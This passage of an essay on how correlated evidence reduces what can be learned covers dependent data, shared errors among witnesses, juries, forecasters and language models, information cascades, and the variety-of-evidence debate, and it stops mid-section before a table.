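The same thousand readings become less useful for one question and more useful for the other. *Learning Without Mixing* (Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues, 2018) proved results of this kind for systems with many linked variables. A system's mixing time is roughly how long it takes to forget its starting state, and the paper showed that linear systems with longer mixing times are easier to learn. The usual approach to dependent data implies the opposite, because it cuts the record into blocks about as long as the mixing time and counts each block as one observation. With 10,000 readings, a mixing time of 100 leaves 100 observations, and a longer mixing time would leave fewer.

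With one variable, they found that how fast the error shrinks depends on a. If a is clearly below 1, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings. If a is very close to 1, the error is inversely proportional to the number of readings. If a is above 1, deviations compound, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of readings.

The improvement depends on stating the answer as a. The room loses a fraction 1 − a of its deviation each minute, which is 1% if a is 0.99. An error of 0.0045 is only about 0.5% of 0.99, but it is 45% of 0.01. The relative error in the rate of loss is about 1 divided by the square root of the effective number of observations, the same number that applies to the average temperature. Someone estimating how quickly the room returns to its set temperature therefore has the equivalent of only about 5 independent readings.

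These results also assume that the observer sees the system's state exactly, but a webcam adds error to every position. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) covers linear systems whose next state depends on several earlier states, as the apple's position does, and again finds no penalty for slow mixing.

### When slow mixing still costs data

In *Learning with little mixing*, Ziemann and Tu (2022) extended the result to many nonlinear laws. They showed that after a "burn-in" period, the error shrinks at the same rate as it would with independent data. The mixing time affects how long the burn-in lasts, but not the rate afterwards. Besides some technical conditions, their proof requires that the true law be among those the learner considers and that the noise be unpredictable from anything that happened earlier.

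The first condition matters because a wrong model produces errors that persist. Suppose someone fits a straight line to a curved relation. While the system stays in a region where the line is too high, it is too high for every reading, so the errors are strongly correlated. *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Nagaraj et al., 2020) proves that no method can avoid the penalty for slow mixing in the worst case if the model may be wrong.

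That worst case is extreme. In *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) point out that dividing the number of observations by the block length is appropriate if every observation is repeated exactly many times. They proved that, for a wide range of models, including wrong ones, the main part of the error depends on how strongly the leftover errors are actually correlated. The mixing time by itself appears only in a smaller part that shrinks faster as data accumulate. The two results are compatible because a slowly mixing system can produce strongly correlated errors but doesn't have to.

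Even a learner with the right set of candidate laws can fail if the system never reaches the conditions where those laws differ. *Conditional Flow Matching for Transport Between Markov Processes* (2026) constructs two models that behave identically except in one region. If the system mixes slowly, a short record may include no visits to that region, and then no method can reliably tell the models apart. Videos of apples falling in a garden come close to this situation, because conditions there are far from those in which Newton's and Einstein's theories differ noticeably.

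A proof that learning is possible can also fall far short of a usable method. *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing* (2026) shows how to work out which variables in a network directly influence each other from a single record of them updating one at a time, without waiting for the system to mix. According to the paper's experiments, the record would have to be too long to be practical.

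### When nobody knows the dependence

To remove a shared error, a reasoner must know something about how the errors are related. An ideal reasoner who is uncertain about this can assign a probability to each possibility and average over them, as in the example of the sensor whose second reading might be a copy. In practice, people usually estimate the correlation from cases where they later found out the truth. Without the truth, they can only see how much the sources agree, and a shared error doesn't cause disagreement.

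Estimating the correlation between sources requires a long track record. With m past cases, the typical error in the estimate is about (1−ρ²)/√m. For a true correlation of 0.5 and twenty cases, this is 0.17, so an estimate of 0.33 or 0.67 would be unsurprising. An unlimited number of sources would be worth 3 independent ones if every pair had a correlation of 0.33, but only 1.5 at 0.67. The number of correlations to estimate also grows quickly, from 45 for ten sources to 4,950 for a hundred.

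A wrong correction for dependence can be worse than none. Suppose one thermometer has a typical error of 1 degree, another has a typical error of 2 degrees, and the correlation between their errors is 0.9. The best combination takes 1.57 times the first reading and subtracts 0.57 times the second. The second reading is used mainly to estimate and subtract the error the two share, which reduces the variance from 1 to 0.54. If the errors were independent, adding the second thermometer would reduce the variance only to 0.80. But if the real correlation is 0.5, the weights chosen for 0.9 give a variance of about 2, twice that of the first thermometer alone.

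When the data form a single long series, an analyst can try to measure the dependence from the series itself. *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time* (2026) proves that this takes a certain minimum amount of data, whatever the method. A short record can mislead. If a scale's calibration jumps about once a year, it will probably look steady over a month of daily weighings.

Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in the 1990s, is a cautious rule for combining estimates when engineers know how precise each one is but nothing about how the errors are related. One of its uses is for robots that share estimates of their positions. If two robots repeatedly exchange estimates and treat each one they receive as independent, the variance they calculate halves with every exchange. After ten exchanges it is less than a thousandth of the original,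 although neither robot has measured anything new.

For two estimates of one number, with variances V₁ and V₂, independence would justify adding the precisions:

1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂

Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them instead, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

1/V = w/V₁ + (1−w)/V₂

The combined estimate uses the same weights:

estimate = V × [w × (first estimate)/V₁ + (1−w) × (second estimate)/V₂]

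If the two estimates are equally precise, V equals V₁ for every choice of w, so adding the second estimate does not reduce V at all. If one is more precise, the best choice is to put all the weight on it. This is the only safe answer if ρ could be as high as 1, because the average of two estimates with equal variance V₁ has a variance of V₁(1+ρ)/2, which could then be as high as V₁. Someone who knows that ρ is at most 0.5 can safely claim a variance a quarter lower than V₁.

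The rule is more useful when the estimates are good at different things. Suppose one tracking station locates a boat to within 1 meter east to west but only 10 meters north to south, while another does the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives an error of about 1.4 meters in each direction, compared with 1 meter if the stations' errors were known to be independent. The rule keeps most of the benefit of combining the estimates, and the error it gives is never too small, whatever the correlation, as long as neither station's stated error is too small. It loses the most when there are many independent estimates of a single number. Averaging ten equally precise estimates would reduce the variance by 90%, but covariance intersection gives the same variance as for one estimate.

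### Experiments that break a shared error

An experimenter can often arrange measurements so that a shared error cancels, without having to estimate it. Suppose a scale drifts upward by one gram with every weighing. Weighing objects A and B in the order A, A, B, B adds 0 and 1 grams to the readings for A and 2 and 3 grams to those for B, so on average B appears 2 grams too heavy relative to A. In the order A, B, B, A, the drift adds an average of 1.5 grams to each, and the comparison is correct. This order needs no extra weighings and works for any steady drift, even if the experimenter doesn't know the rate.

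If the drift is irregular, weighing the objects in random order keeps it from consistently favoring one of them. The drift then acts like ordinary random error, which shrinks as the number of weighings grows. A second instrument with different faults can also help, because its errors won't follow the same drift.

A control can separate the effects of two causes that always occur together. In titotal's example of two apples falling side by side, the flow of air might draw them together in every video, just as gravity would. An experimenter could replace one apple with a hollow copy of the same shape and surface. If the copy fell at the same speed as the other apple, the air flow would be almost unchanged, but the gravitational pull on the other apple would be much weaker. Any difference between the two experiments would then be mostly due to gravity. With apples, the effect is still far too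 small to film, so the experimenter would also have to increase it and reduce other disturbances.

Cavendish did both with his heavy lead balls and enclosed balance. He also moved the large balls from one side of the small ones to the other, which reversed the direction of the pull. If the pull twists the wire by an angle θ and some steady disturbance twists it by b, the two positions give readings of b + θ and b − θ. Subtracting the second from the first cancels b and leaves 2θ.

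A disturbance that reversed along with the balls would not have cancelled in the subtraction, so the method depends on moving the balls without changing anything else. Someone who only watches recordings can't choose what to move, but they can use the same subtraction if a recording happens to show both arrangements. Videos of apples falling in gardens won't show both arrangements, however many of them there are.

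## Witnesses, experts and voters who share evidence

An experimenter can reorder weighings or change instruments to cancel a shared error. People who rely on what others tell them can rarely do this, and they often don't know whether their sources used the same evidence, talked to each other or had the same training.

### Two friends and a storm

Pilditch and colleagues give an example in which you think there is a 50% chance of a storm tomorrow. Your friend Alex says there will be one, and then your friend Jessie says so too. Each is passing on a weather forecast, and neither is a meteorologist. Forecasts are right 80% of the time, whether or not a storm is coming. The figures in the example imply that each friend also passes on the forecast correctly 80% of the time.

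If a storm is coming, Alex predicts it when the forecast is right and he repeats it correctly, or when the forecast is wrong and he reverses it by mistake. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If no storm is coming, he predicts one with a probability of 0.32. His report of a storm therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 to 1 and raises your belief in a storm from 50% to 68%. If Jessie heard a separate forecast and also predicts a storm, her report has the same ratio, and your belief rises to 0.68² / (0.68² + 0.32²), or 82%.

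If both friends heard the same forecast, it is easier to work out first what the forecast was. Each report multiplies the odds that it predicted a storm by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Two reports make the odds 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Your belief in the storm is then:

0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.06 ≈ 0.76

Two separate forecasts that probably agree are better evidence of a storm than one forecast you have heard about twice. This is true even though, as Pilditch and colleagues point out, you would be surer of what the shared forecast was. You would be only 86% sure of each separate one.

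More friends make the difference larger:

| Friends who predict a storm | Your belief if they heard separate forecasts | Your belief if they heard the same forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 82% | 76% |
| 3 | 91% | 79% |
| 5 | 98% | 79.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | just under 80% |

Even a million friends repeating the same forecast can only make you certain that it predicted a storm, and such forecasts are right 80% of the time. The forecast limits what you can learn from them, like the blurred print of the license plate. After ten friends, an eleventh would add almost nothing, but hearing a second, independent forecast of a storm yourself would raise your belief in a storm from 80% to 94%.

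### Conferring and shared background

Suppose instead that Alex and Jessie each hear a separate forecast correctly, and that Jessie talks to Alex before she talks to you. If she repeats what he told her, her report adds nothing to his. But she might combine the two forecasts, for example by predicting a storm only if both do. Her prediction of a storm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.64/0.04, or 16 to 1, and raises your belief to 94% even if Alex tells you nothing. A prediction based only on her own forecast would have raised your belief to 80%.

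The same conversation makes her less informative when she predicts no storm. Your belief then falls only to 27%, instead of the 20% it would have reached if she hadn't asked Alex. If Alex has already told you there will be no storm, her agreement adds nothing, because she would have agreed whatever her own forecast was. Your belief would stay at 20%, whereas two friends who hadn't talked would have brought it down to 6%. Pilditch and colleagues therefore warn that the effect of conferring can depend on whether the sources agree, disagree or have not all reported yet.

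Experts' errors can be correlated because the experts share a background. Suppose two doctors trained at the same school, and its teaching is equally likely to be good or useless. If it is good, its graduates are right 80% of the time, and if it is useless, they are right 50% of the time. Each doctor then has a 65% chance of being right. If you learn that one of them got an earlier case wrong, the probability that the teaching is good falls from 50% to 29%, and the other doctor's chance of being right falls to 59%. If they had trained at unrelated schools, one doctor's mistake would be no reason to doubt the other.

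### A friend who passes on a summary

Now suppose you hear only from Danny, who has talked to both Alex and Jessie and tells you there will be a storm. Pilditch and colleagues use this case to argue that Bayesian networks can't determine how much weight to give testimony that has passed through other people.

A network needs a table with the probability of each thing Danny might say, given what he heard. In Pilditch and colleagues' example, he predicts a storm 70% of the time if both friends did, 30% if neither did, and 50% if they disagreed. With this table, your belief rises to 57% whether the friends heard the same forecast or separate ones. Pilditch and colleagues consider this result trivial because they gave Danny the same table in both cases. They argue that someone would have to put any difference into the table by hand, although the network was supposed to calculate how large the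 difference should be.

This part of the argument depends on the particular table. In it, each friend who predicts a storm makes Danny 20 percentage points more likely to predict one, so only the average number of such friends matters. Sharing a forecast changes how often the friends agree, but not that average. With other tables, the network does calculate a difference:

| When Danny predicts a storm | Your belief if the friends heard separate forecasts | Your belief if they heard the same forecast |
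|---|---|---|
| With the probabilities above | 57% | 57% |
| Only if both friends did | 82% | 76% |
| If at least one friend did | 62.5% | 63.6% |

In the last row, the shared forecast makes Danny's report slightly stronger evidence. When no storm is coming, friends who share a forecast tend to raise false alarms on the same days, so Danny hears false alarms on fewer days.

Pilditch and colleagues also argue, more fundamentally, that the table describes how Danny actually behaves, not how he ought to weigh what he hears. One could reply by calculating what he should believe in one network and using the answer to fill in his table in another. Some models of social networks, for example, assume that people assert a claim only when their belief in it passes a threshold. If Danny knows where his friends got their information and speaks only when he is at least 80% sure, he will predict a storm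 when two friends with separate forecasts predict one (82%) but stay silent when the two shared a forecast (76%). Pilditch and colleagues answer that this replaces the real Danny with a hypothetical one, while the value of his report depends on what the real Danny does.

That is true of every source. Nobody can calculate how much to trust a thermometer without knowing something about it. If you are unsure of Danny's habits, you can assign probabilities to several possible tables and average over them. The example therefore shows that a network needs information about Danny, not that it can't give an answer.

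The practical obstacles they list are more serious. Hardly anyone knows who has talked to whom beyond their own acquaintances. People also talk back and forth, which creates loops that standard Bayesian networks don't allow. Even if everyone reasons perfectly and knows the whole network, working backwards from people's beliefs to the original evidence can take far too much computation.

An easier solution is for people to pass on details. If Sue, Janice and Steve each tell you that someone saw a bear, you may think there were three sightings, but if they all say that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10 p.m., you know there was one.

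### Juries that see the same evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes. Suppose an odd number n of jurors choose between two verdicts. Each has the same probability p of choosing the right one, p is greater than one half, and the votes are conditionally independent given the truth. The probability that the majority is right is then:

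M = sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from n. By the theorem, M rises with the number of jurors and approaches 1. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three jurors, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101.

The independence premise is much stronger than it looks. A secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another's votes, but the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes still depend on each other if they have common causes. Jurors hear the same witnesses, and the same noise or heat in the room may distract them all.

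*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows why shared evidence violates Condorcet's premise. If you knew for certain that a defendant was guilty, and the first ten jurors all voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence in court was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's premise, the first ten votes would not change what you expect from the eleventh juror.

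In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence, and the votes are independent once the evidence is fixed. They compare each juror with an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but doesn't know the truth. Evidence is misleading if even this observer would reach the wrong verdict, as might happen if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Let q be the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and let p now be the probability that a juror agrees with the ideal observer. Condorcet's formula for M then gives the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer. If p is the same for all evidence, the majority is right when it agrees with the observer and the evidence is sound, or when it disagrees and the evidence is misleading:

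probability that the majority is right = qM + (1−q)(1−M)

As the jury grows, M approaches 1 and the expression approaches q. Adding jurors corrects for mistakes in reading the evidence but doesn't improve the evidence itself.

| Jurors | Condorcet's model, p = 60% | Shared evidence, p = 60% and q = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 88% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

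This also limits what a verdict can prove. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial, and q is 90% in both cases. Under Condorcet's model, twelve unanimous votes to convict would make guilt 99.2% probable. With shared evidence, they would make it 89.4% probable, and no number of votes could raise it above 90%. Dietrich and List conclude that a court requiring a probability above 95% could not convict even if ten million jurors voted unanimously to do so.

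That conclusion is a little too strict for real trials, because a single q averages over strong and weak cases. If jurors find strong evidence easier to interpret, a lopsided vote suggests that the evidence in that trial was strong, and it could justify more confidence than 90%. It still can't justify more confidence than an ideal observer would have given the same evidence.

The accuracy of individual jurors does not determine how accurate a large jury can be. In the table, a single juror is right 58% of the time and a very large jury 90% of the time. But jurors would also be right 58% of the time if they each had a 90% chance of being right in six cases out of ten and a 10% chance in the other four. A very large jury would then be right in only 60% of cases, hardly better than one juror. The most general theorem in *Jury Theorems* covers both examples. It is stated without reference to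 an ideal observer and allows for circumstances in which most voters go wrong. Larger groups do better as long as such circumstances aren't too common, but the group "cannot beat the facts", as the entry puts it.

### How often experts and language models err together

In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) studied panels of human experts who had estimated quantities with known values. They recorded whether each estimate was too high or too low, and tested whether experts on the same panel erred in the same direction more often than chance would explain. They rejected independence in 12 of the 26 panels they tested. In one panel of eight experts, the average correlation was about 0.55. Kallen and Cooke thought the panels showed less dependence overall than many people would have expected, but most of the panels for which they did not reject independence had answered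 few questions, which makes dependence hard to detect.

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some shared errors occur because a wrong answer is tempting, rather than because of shared training. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives this as a frequent reason why models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models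 from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and found that their votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas unanimous errors would have been extremely rare if the votes were independent. Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 newer models, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations.

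### Information cascades

People who decide one after another can lose evidence even if they start with independent information and make no mistakes in reasoning. Suppose a town has two restaurants, A and B, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Six visitors choose in turn. Each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time, and can see earlier visitors' choices but not their tips. A visitor whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own tip.

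The six tips are, in order, A, A, B, B, B and B. The first visitor chooses A. The second infers that the first had a tip for A, has another, and also chooses A. The third has a tip for B but can infer two tips for A. The odds in favor of A are:

7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3

The third visitor therefore chooses A, with 70% confidence. A tip for A would have led to the same choice, so nobody can learn the third visitor's tip from that choice. The fourth visitor is then in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them, so all six choose A. Economists call this an information cascade.

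Someone who saw all six tips would favor B by 5.4 to 1, because four tips point to B and two to A. Someone who saw only the six choices, and understood how the visitors made them, could infer only the first two tips and would favor A by 5.4 to 1. Treating each choice as a separate tip would lead them to favor A by 161 to 1.

Adding more visitors wouldn't make the crowd more likely to settle on the better restaurant. The first two tips are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, they cancel out and the next two visitors start afresh. The crowd therefore settles on the worse restaurant with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. If 101 visitors voted on their tips without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong less than one time in 10,000.

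Nobody in the line counts the same evidence twice. The third visitor is right to follow the first two, but doing so hides a tip that later visitors could have used. Telling people the tips as well as the choices would prevent this. A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on little evidence. If a seventh visitor has a tip for B from a critic who is right 90% of the time, the tip's ratio of 9 to 1 for B outweighs the 5.4 to 1 for A, so the visitor chooses B.

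### Pooling evidence without counting it twice

When people can discuss their reasons, they can combine the evidence itself. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, illustrate this with a coin. Ahmed has seen 100 tosses, of which 30 were heads, and Beatrice has seen 10, of which 3 were heads. Both estimate the chance of heads on the next toss at 30%. If no toss was seen by both, they have 33 heads in 110 tosses between them. If Beatrice's ten tosses were among Ahmed's hundred, they have only 30 in 100. In general:

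heads in the pool = Ahmed's heads + Beatrice's heads − heads both saw

tosses in the pool = Ahmed's tosses + Beatrice's tosses − tosses both saw

The overlap can change the estimate as well as the amount of evidence. If the only tosses they both saw were Beatrice's three heads, their combined evidence is 30 heads in 107 tosses, or 28%. If they were her seven tails, it is 33 heads in 103 tosses, or 32%. Averaging the two estimates gives 30% in every case, and doesn't show how much new evidence should change the estimate. Ten more heads in a row should raise it to 65% for someone who had seen 3 heads in 10 tosses, but only to 36% for someone who had seen 33 in 110.

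In a more realistic example, Ahmed and Beatrice are deciding whether to hire a television developer. Ahmed knows eight of the developer's shows, six of which succeeded, and Beatrice also knows eight, two of which succeeded. Both initially consider every success rate equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the shows each knows. Ahmed therefore estimates the chance of success at 7/10 and Beatrice at 3/10.

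When they compare lists, they find that two failures are on both. Together they know of 14 shows, 8 of them successes. Adding the imaginary success and failure once, not once for each person, gives 9/16, or 56%. The simple average is 50%. Adding up both lists without checking for overlap also gives 50%, because it counts two failures twice.

Babic and colleagues build on Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987), which also dealt with experts whose opinions depend on shared information. Their method requires people to list their evidence, but they show that it is useful even when nobody can. Suppose two people have each seen ten tosses and, without adding imaginary tosses, both estimate 70%. If they saw the same seven heads but different tails, their combined evidence is 7 heads in 13 tosses, or 54%. If they saw the same three tails but different heads, it is 14 heads in 17 tosses,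 or 82%. Any group estimate outside that range is unreasonable, whatever the overlap.

### Averaging, multiplying and extremizing

A decision-maker often has only the experts' final probabilities. Babic and colleagues imagine that a company's heads of marketing, finance and operations each put the chance of breaking even next year at 97%. The average is 97%, but if the three relied on largely separate evidence, the combined probability should be higher, because each has reasons for confidence that the others lack.

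If their evidence is conditionally independent given the outcome, the correct formula is:

combined odds = prior odds × (first person's odds / prior odds) × (second person's odds / prior odds) × …

Three executives each put the probability that a company will break even at 97%, or odds of about 32 to 1. If nine companies in ten break even, the prior odds are 9 to 1. Dividing each executive's odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio of that executive's evidence, about 3.6. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, the combined odds are 9 × 3.6³, or about 417 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. If all three relied only on the same report, the probability would remain 97%.

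Most groups share some of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose three forecasters want to know whether a bill will pass, and start from even odds. All three read the same poll, which provides one bit of evidence that it will. Each then interviews a different legislator and gains one more bit in favor. Each forecaster now has two bits, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

| Method | Bits counted | Odds | Probability |
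|---|---|---|---|
| Average the forecasts | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Count every piece of evidence once | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Multiply the odds | 6 | 64 to 1 | 98% |

Averaging gives the group no more credit for three interviews than for one. Multiplying counts the poll three times.

Satopää and colleagues, in a 2014 paper on combining forecasts, used a method that can land between the two. They averaged the logarithms of the forecasters' odds and then multiplied the result by a number greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. This is called extremizing. Each forecaster has only part of the group's information and is therefore right to be cautious, but the group as a whole has less reason for caution. In the example, the average is two bits and the correct total is four, so the right multiplier is 2. If each of N forecasters has c bits that everyone shares and s bits of their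 own, it is:

multiplier = (c + Ns) / (c + s)

The multiplier is 1 if all the evidence is shared and N if none of it is. Forecasters seldom know c and s, but an analyst can estimate the multiplier from past questions whose answers are now known. That estimate may be wrong for a different group. If the three forecasters had read the poll and skipped the interviews, each would correctly say 67%, and a multiplier of 2 would wrongly raise this to 80%.

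Pushing an average forecast away from 50% also assumes that the probability was 50% before any evidence. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain disease, and two doctors with separate evidence each put a patient's probability at 20%. Each doctor's evidence favors the disease, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, so together they should raise the probability to 36%. Doubling the logarithm of their average odds would instead lower it to 6%, because 20% is below 50%.

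Multiplying odds and strong extremizing are both unsuited to questions about a frequency. Babic and colleagues consider two people who have each seen about 100 successes in 1,000 trials and expect another success with a probability of 10%. Multiplying their odds gives about 1%. But if they watched different trials, together they have seen about 200 successes in 2,000 trials, and the probability is still about 10%. Their separate evidence makes them more certain of the rate, but the next trial is still a matter of chance.

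## Repeating one test or using different tests

Someone who can choose what evidence to collect next has to decide whether to repeat a test or try a different one. Philosophers of science call the usual advice the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of one kind. (In this literature, to confirm a hypothesis is to raise its probability, not to prove it.)

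Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, takes as an example the hypothesis that France has high unemployment partly because its unemployment benefits last a long time. Industrial countries with longer benefits tend to have more unemployment, but something else might cause both. In Austria, a 1989 reform changed how long benefits last, and the job seekers it affected stayed unemployed for longer. This finding has a different weakness, since Austria's job market may not work like France's. Economists regard the two findings together as stronger support than either kind of evidence alone.

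### Two accounts of why variety helps

In 1982 Paul Horwich proposed that varied evidence is better because it rules out more rival hypotheses. Take the hypothesis that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it. Measurements at 100, 101 and 102 grams may fit this perfectly, but they also fit almost any gentle curve. Measurements at 100, 500 and 1,000 grams rule out most of those curves.

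Andrew Wayne later constructed a counterexample in which every rival made the varied evidence less probable than the uniform evidence. The varied evidence still lowered the probability of the hypothesis from 20% to 11%, while the uniform evidence raised it to 21%. Fitelson (1997), in *Wayne, Horwich, and Evidential Diversity*, replies that the comparison is unfair because the hypothesis also made the varied evidence improbable. If the hypothesis gives both sets of evidence the same probability, and every rival gives the varied set a lower one, then by Bayes' theorem the varied set confirms more. Fitelson still considers the account incomplete, because spreading out the measurements doesn't always rule out more rivals. For example, if the hypothesis is a wavy line and its rival is a straight one, widely spaced measurements may fall where the two lines cross.

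John Earman, and separately Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, explained variety by how poorly the results predict one another. If a hypothesis guarantees every result, then:

P(H | E₁, …, Eₙ) = P(H) / [P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁, …, Eₙ₋₁)]

After each new result, the probability of the hypothesis is its previous probability divided by how probable that result was beforehand. If the hypothesis is at 25%, repeating an old test whose result is already 95% certain can raise it only to 26%, but a new test whose result has a 50% chance can raise it to 50%.

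Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, object that hypotheses seldom guarantee results. A disease, for example, doesn't always cause its symptoms. In such cases, the second result multiplies the probability of the hypothesis by P(E₂ | H, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁). Dependence can raise both the numerator and the denominator, so a predictable result can still be strong evidence.

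### Independent support

Fitelson, in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2001), defines independence by the support that evidence gives. Two pieces of evidence are confirmationally independent regarding a hypothesis if each supports it to the same degree whether or not the other is already known. With support measured by the likelihood ratio, the condition for A and B is:

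P(B | H, A) / P(B | not H, A) = P(B | H) / P(B | not H)

How much a second result seems to add depends on how support is measured. Two conditionally independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, raise a probability from 50% to 80% and then to 94%. Measured by the gain in percentage points, the second result gives less than half as much support as the first. Fitelson argues that only a small group of measures based on likelihoods treat independent support correctly.

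Conditional independence guarantees confirmational independence on this measure, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, two blood tests might be run on one sample that has a 50% chance of having dried out. On a dried-out sample, both tests are always negative. On a good one, each is positive for 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it, independently of the other. The first positive has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4. It also shows that the sample is good, which doubles the probability of a second positive for sick and healthy people alike. The results are therefore not conditionally independent, but the second positive has a ratio of 0.8/0.2, again 4. A second negative is weaker evidence than the first, with a ratio of 0.95 rather than 0.67, because both may come from a dried-out sample.

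### When one instrument confirms more than two

Bovens and Hartmann asked whether a second positive result is better evidence if it comes from the same instrument or from another one. Their model has four variables:

- The hypothesis is true with probability h.
- It has a testable consequence, which holds with probability p if the hypothesis is true and a lower probability q if it is false.
- The instrument is reliable with probability r.
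- The report is always correct if the instrument is reliable. If it isn't, the report is positive with probability a, whether or not the consequence holds.

For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a patient has a disease, and the consequence is that a certain protein is in the blood. A clinic has some secondhand machines that test for the protein. Bovens and Hartmann use h = 0.5, p = 0.9, q = 0.1, r = 0.2 and a = 0.2, so each machine has a 20% chance of working, and a broken one gives a positive result at random 20% of the time.

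If one machine gives two yeses, the probabilities are:

with the protein: r + (1−r)a² = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.232

without it: (1−r)a² = 0.032

For one yes from each of two machines, they are:

with the protein: [r + (1−r)a]² = 0.36² = 0.130

without it: [(1−r)a]² = 0.16² = 0.026

The protein is only a sign of the disease, so we have to weight these probabilities by p and q. Two yeses from one machine have a probability of 0.9 × 0.232 + 0.1 × 0.032 = 0.212 if the patient has the disease, and 0.1 × 0.232 + 0.9 × 0.032 = 0.052 if the patient doesn't. The ratio is 4.1 to 1, which raises the probability of disease to 80%. For two machines, the ratio is 3.3 to 1 and the probability of disease is 77%.

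One machine does better here because giving the same answer twice is evidence that it works. The probability that it works rises from 20% to 38% after one yes and 76% after two. With two machines, the probability that at least one works reaches only 67%. The second yes was also more predictable with one machine (51%) than with two (30%), so the stronger evidence was less varied by Earman's standard.

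Bovens and Hartmann prove that one instrument beats two whenever (1−a)(1−r), the probability that an instrument is unreliable and gives a negative result, is more than one half. One instrument therefore beats two only when the instruments would miss a true consequence more than half the time, and few people would knowingly rely on such instruments.

The result also compares only cases in which both reports are positive, but the clinic must choose its tests before it sees any reports. If one machine used twice gives a yes and a no, it must be broken, and the clinic learns nothing about the patient. A yes and a no from two machines still raise the probability of disease to 61%, because either report might have come from a working machine and a yes is less likely than a no to occur by chance. Averaged over all possible results, two machines provide 0.047 bits of information about the disease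 and one machine used twice provides 0.045, so the clinic should plan to use both machines even in this example.

### Faults that repeat

Claveau's main objection is that faulty instruments in science are usually biased, not random. An economist who calculates the same correlation twice from the same data will get the same number, even if the data are misleading. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the second calculation could come out differently, so agreement would be a reason to trust the data.

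Claveau therefore changed one assumption, so that a faulty source either always gives a yes, with probability a, or always gives a no. A second yes from the same source then adds no evidence, while the results for two separate sources don't change. The table applies both versions to the clinic.

| Chance that each machine works | A yes from each of two machines | Two yeses from one machine, random faults | Two yeses from one machine, fixed bias |
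|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 66% | 55% |
| 20% | 77% | 80% | 65% |
| 60% | 89% | 88% | 82% |

When the bias is fixed, using two machines is always better than using one machine twice. In 2025, Pilditch and colleagues still attributed the cases where two machines are not better to the instrument's perceived reliability, as Bovens and Hartmann had. This explanation is incomplete because how an instrument fails matters at least as much as how often it fails.

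Real instruments usually fall between these extremes. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* models reliable instruments that make random errors and biased ones that favor one answer but don't always give it. The thesis still has exceptions in this model, but over a considerably smaller range than in the earlier models. The paper also criticizes Bovens and Hartmann's model because a long run of identical reports never looks too good to be true in it.

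For example, suppose a detector has a 90% chance of being sound, in which case each reading is right 90% of the time. Otherwise it is biased and gives a yes 99% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, two yeses raise it to 89%. Twenty yeses in a row raise it to only 70%, because a sound detector would probably have made a mistake by then. With eighteen yeses and two noes, the probability is 99.4%.

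### Changing the instrument or changing the question

Evidence can also vary in what it tests. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, combined biased instruments with hypotheses that have two testable consequences. In one of their examples, each consequence holds 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. The instrument has a 75% chance of being reliable, and a third of faulty instruments always give a yes. From even odds, one yes raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%. Their formulas give these results for two:

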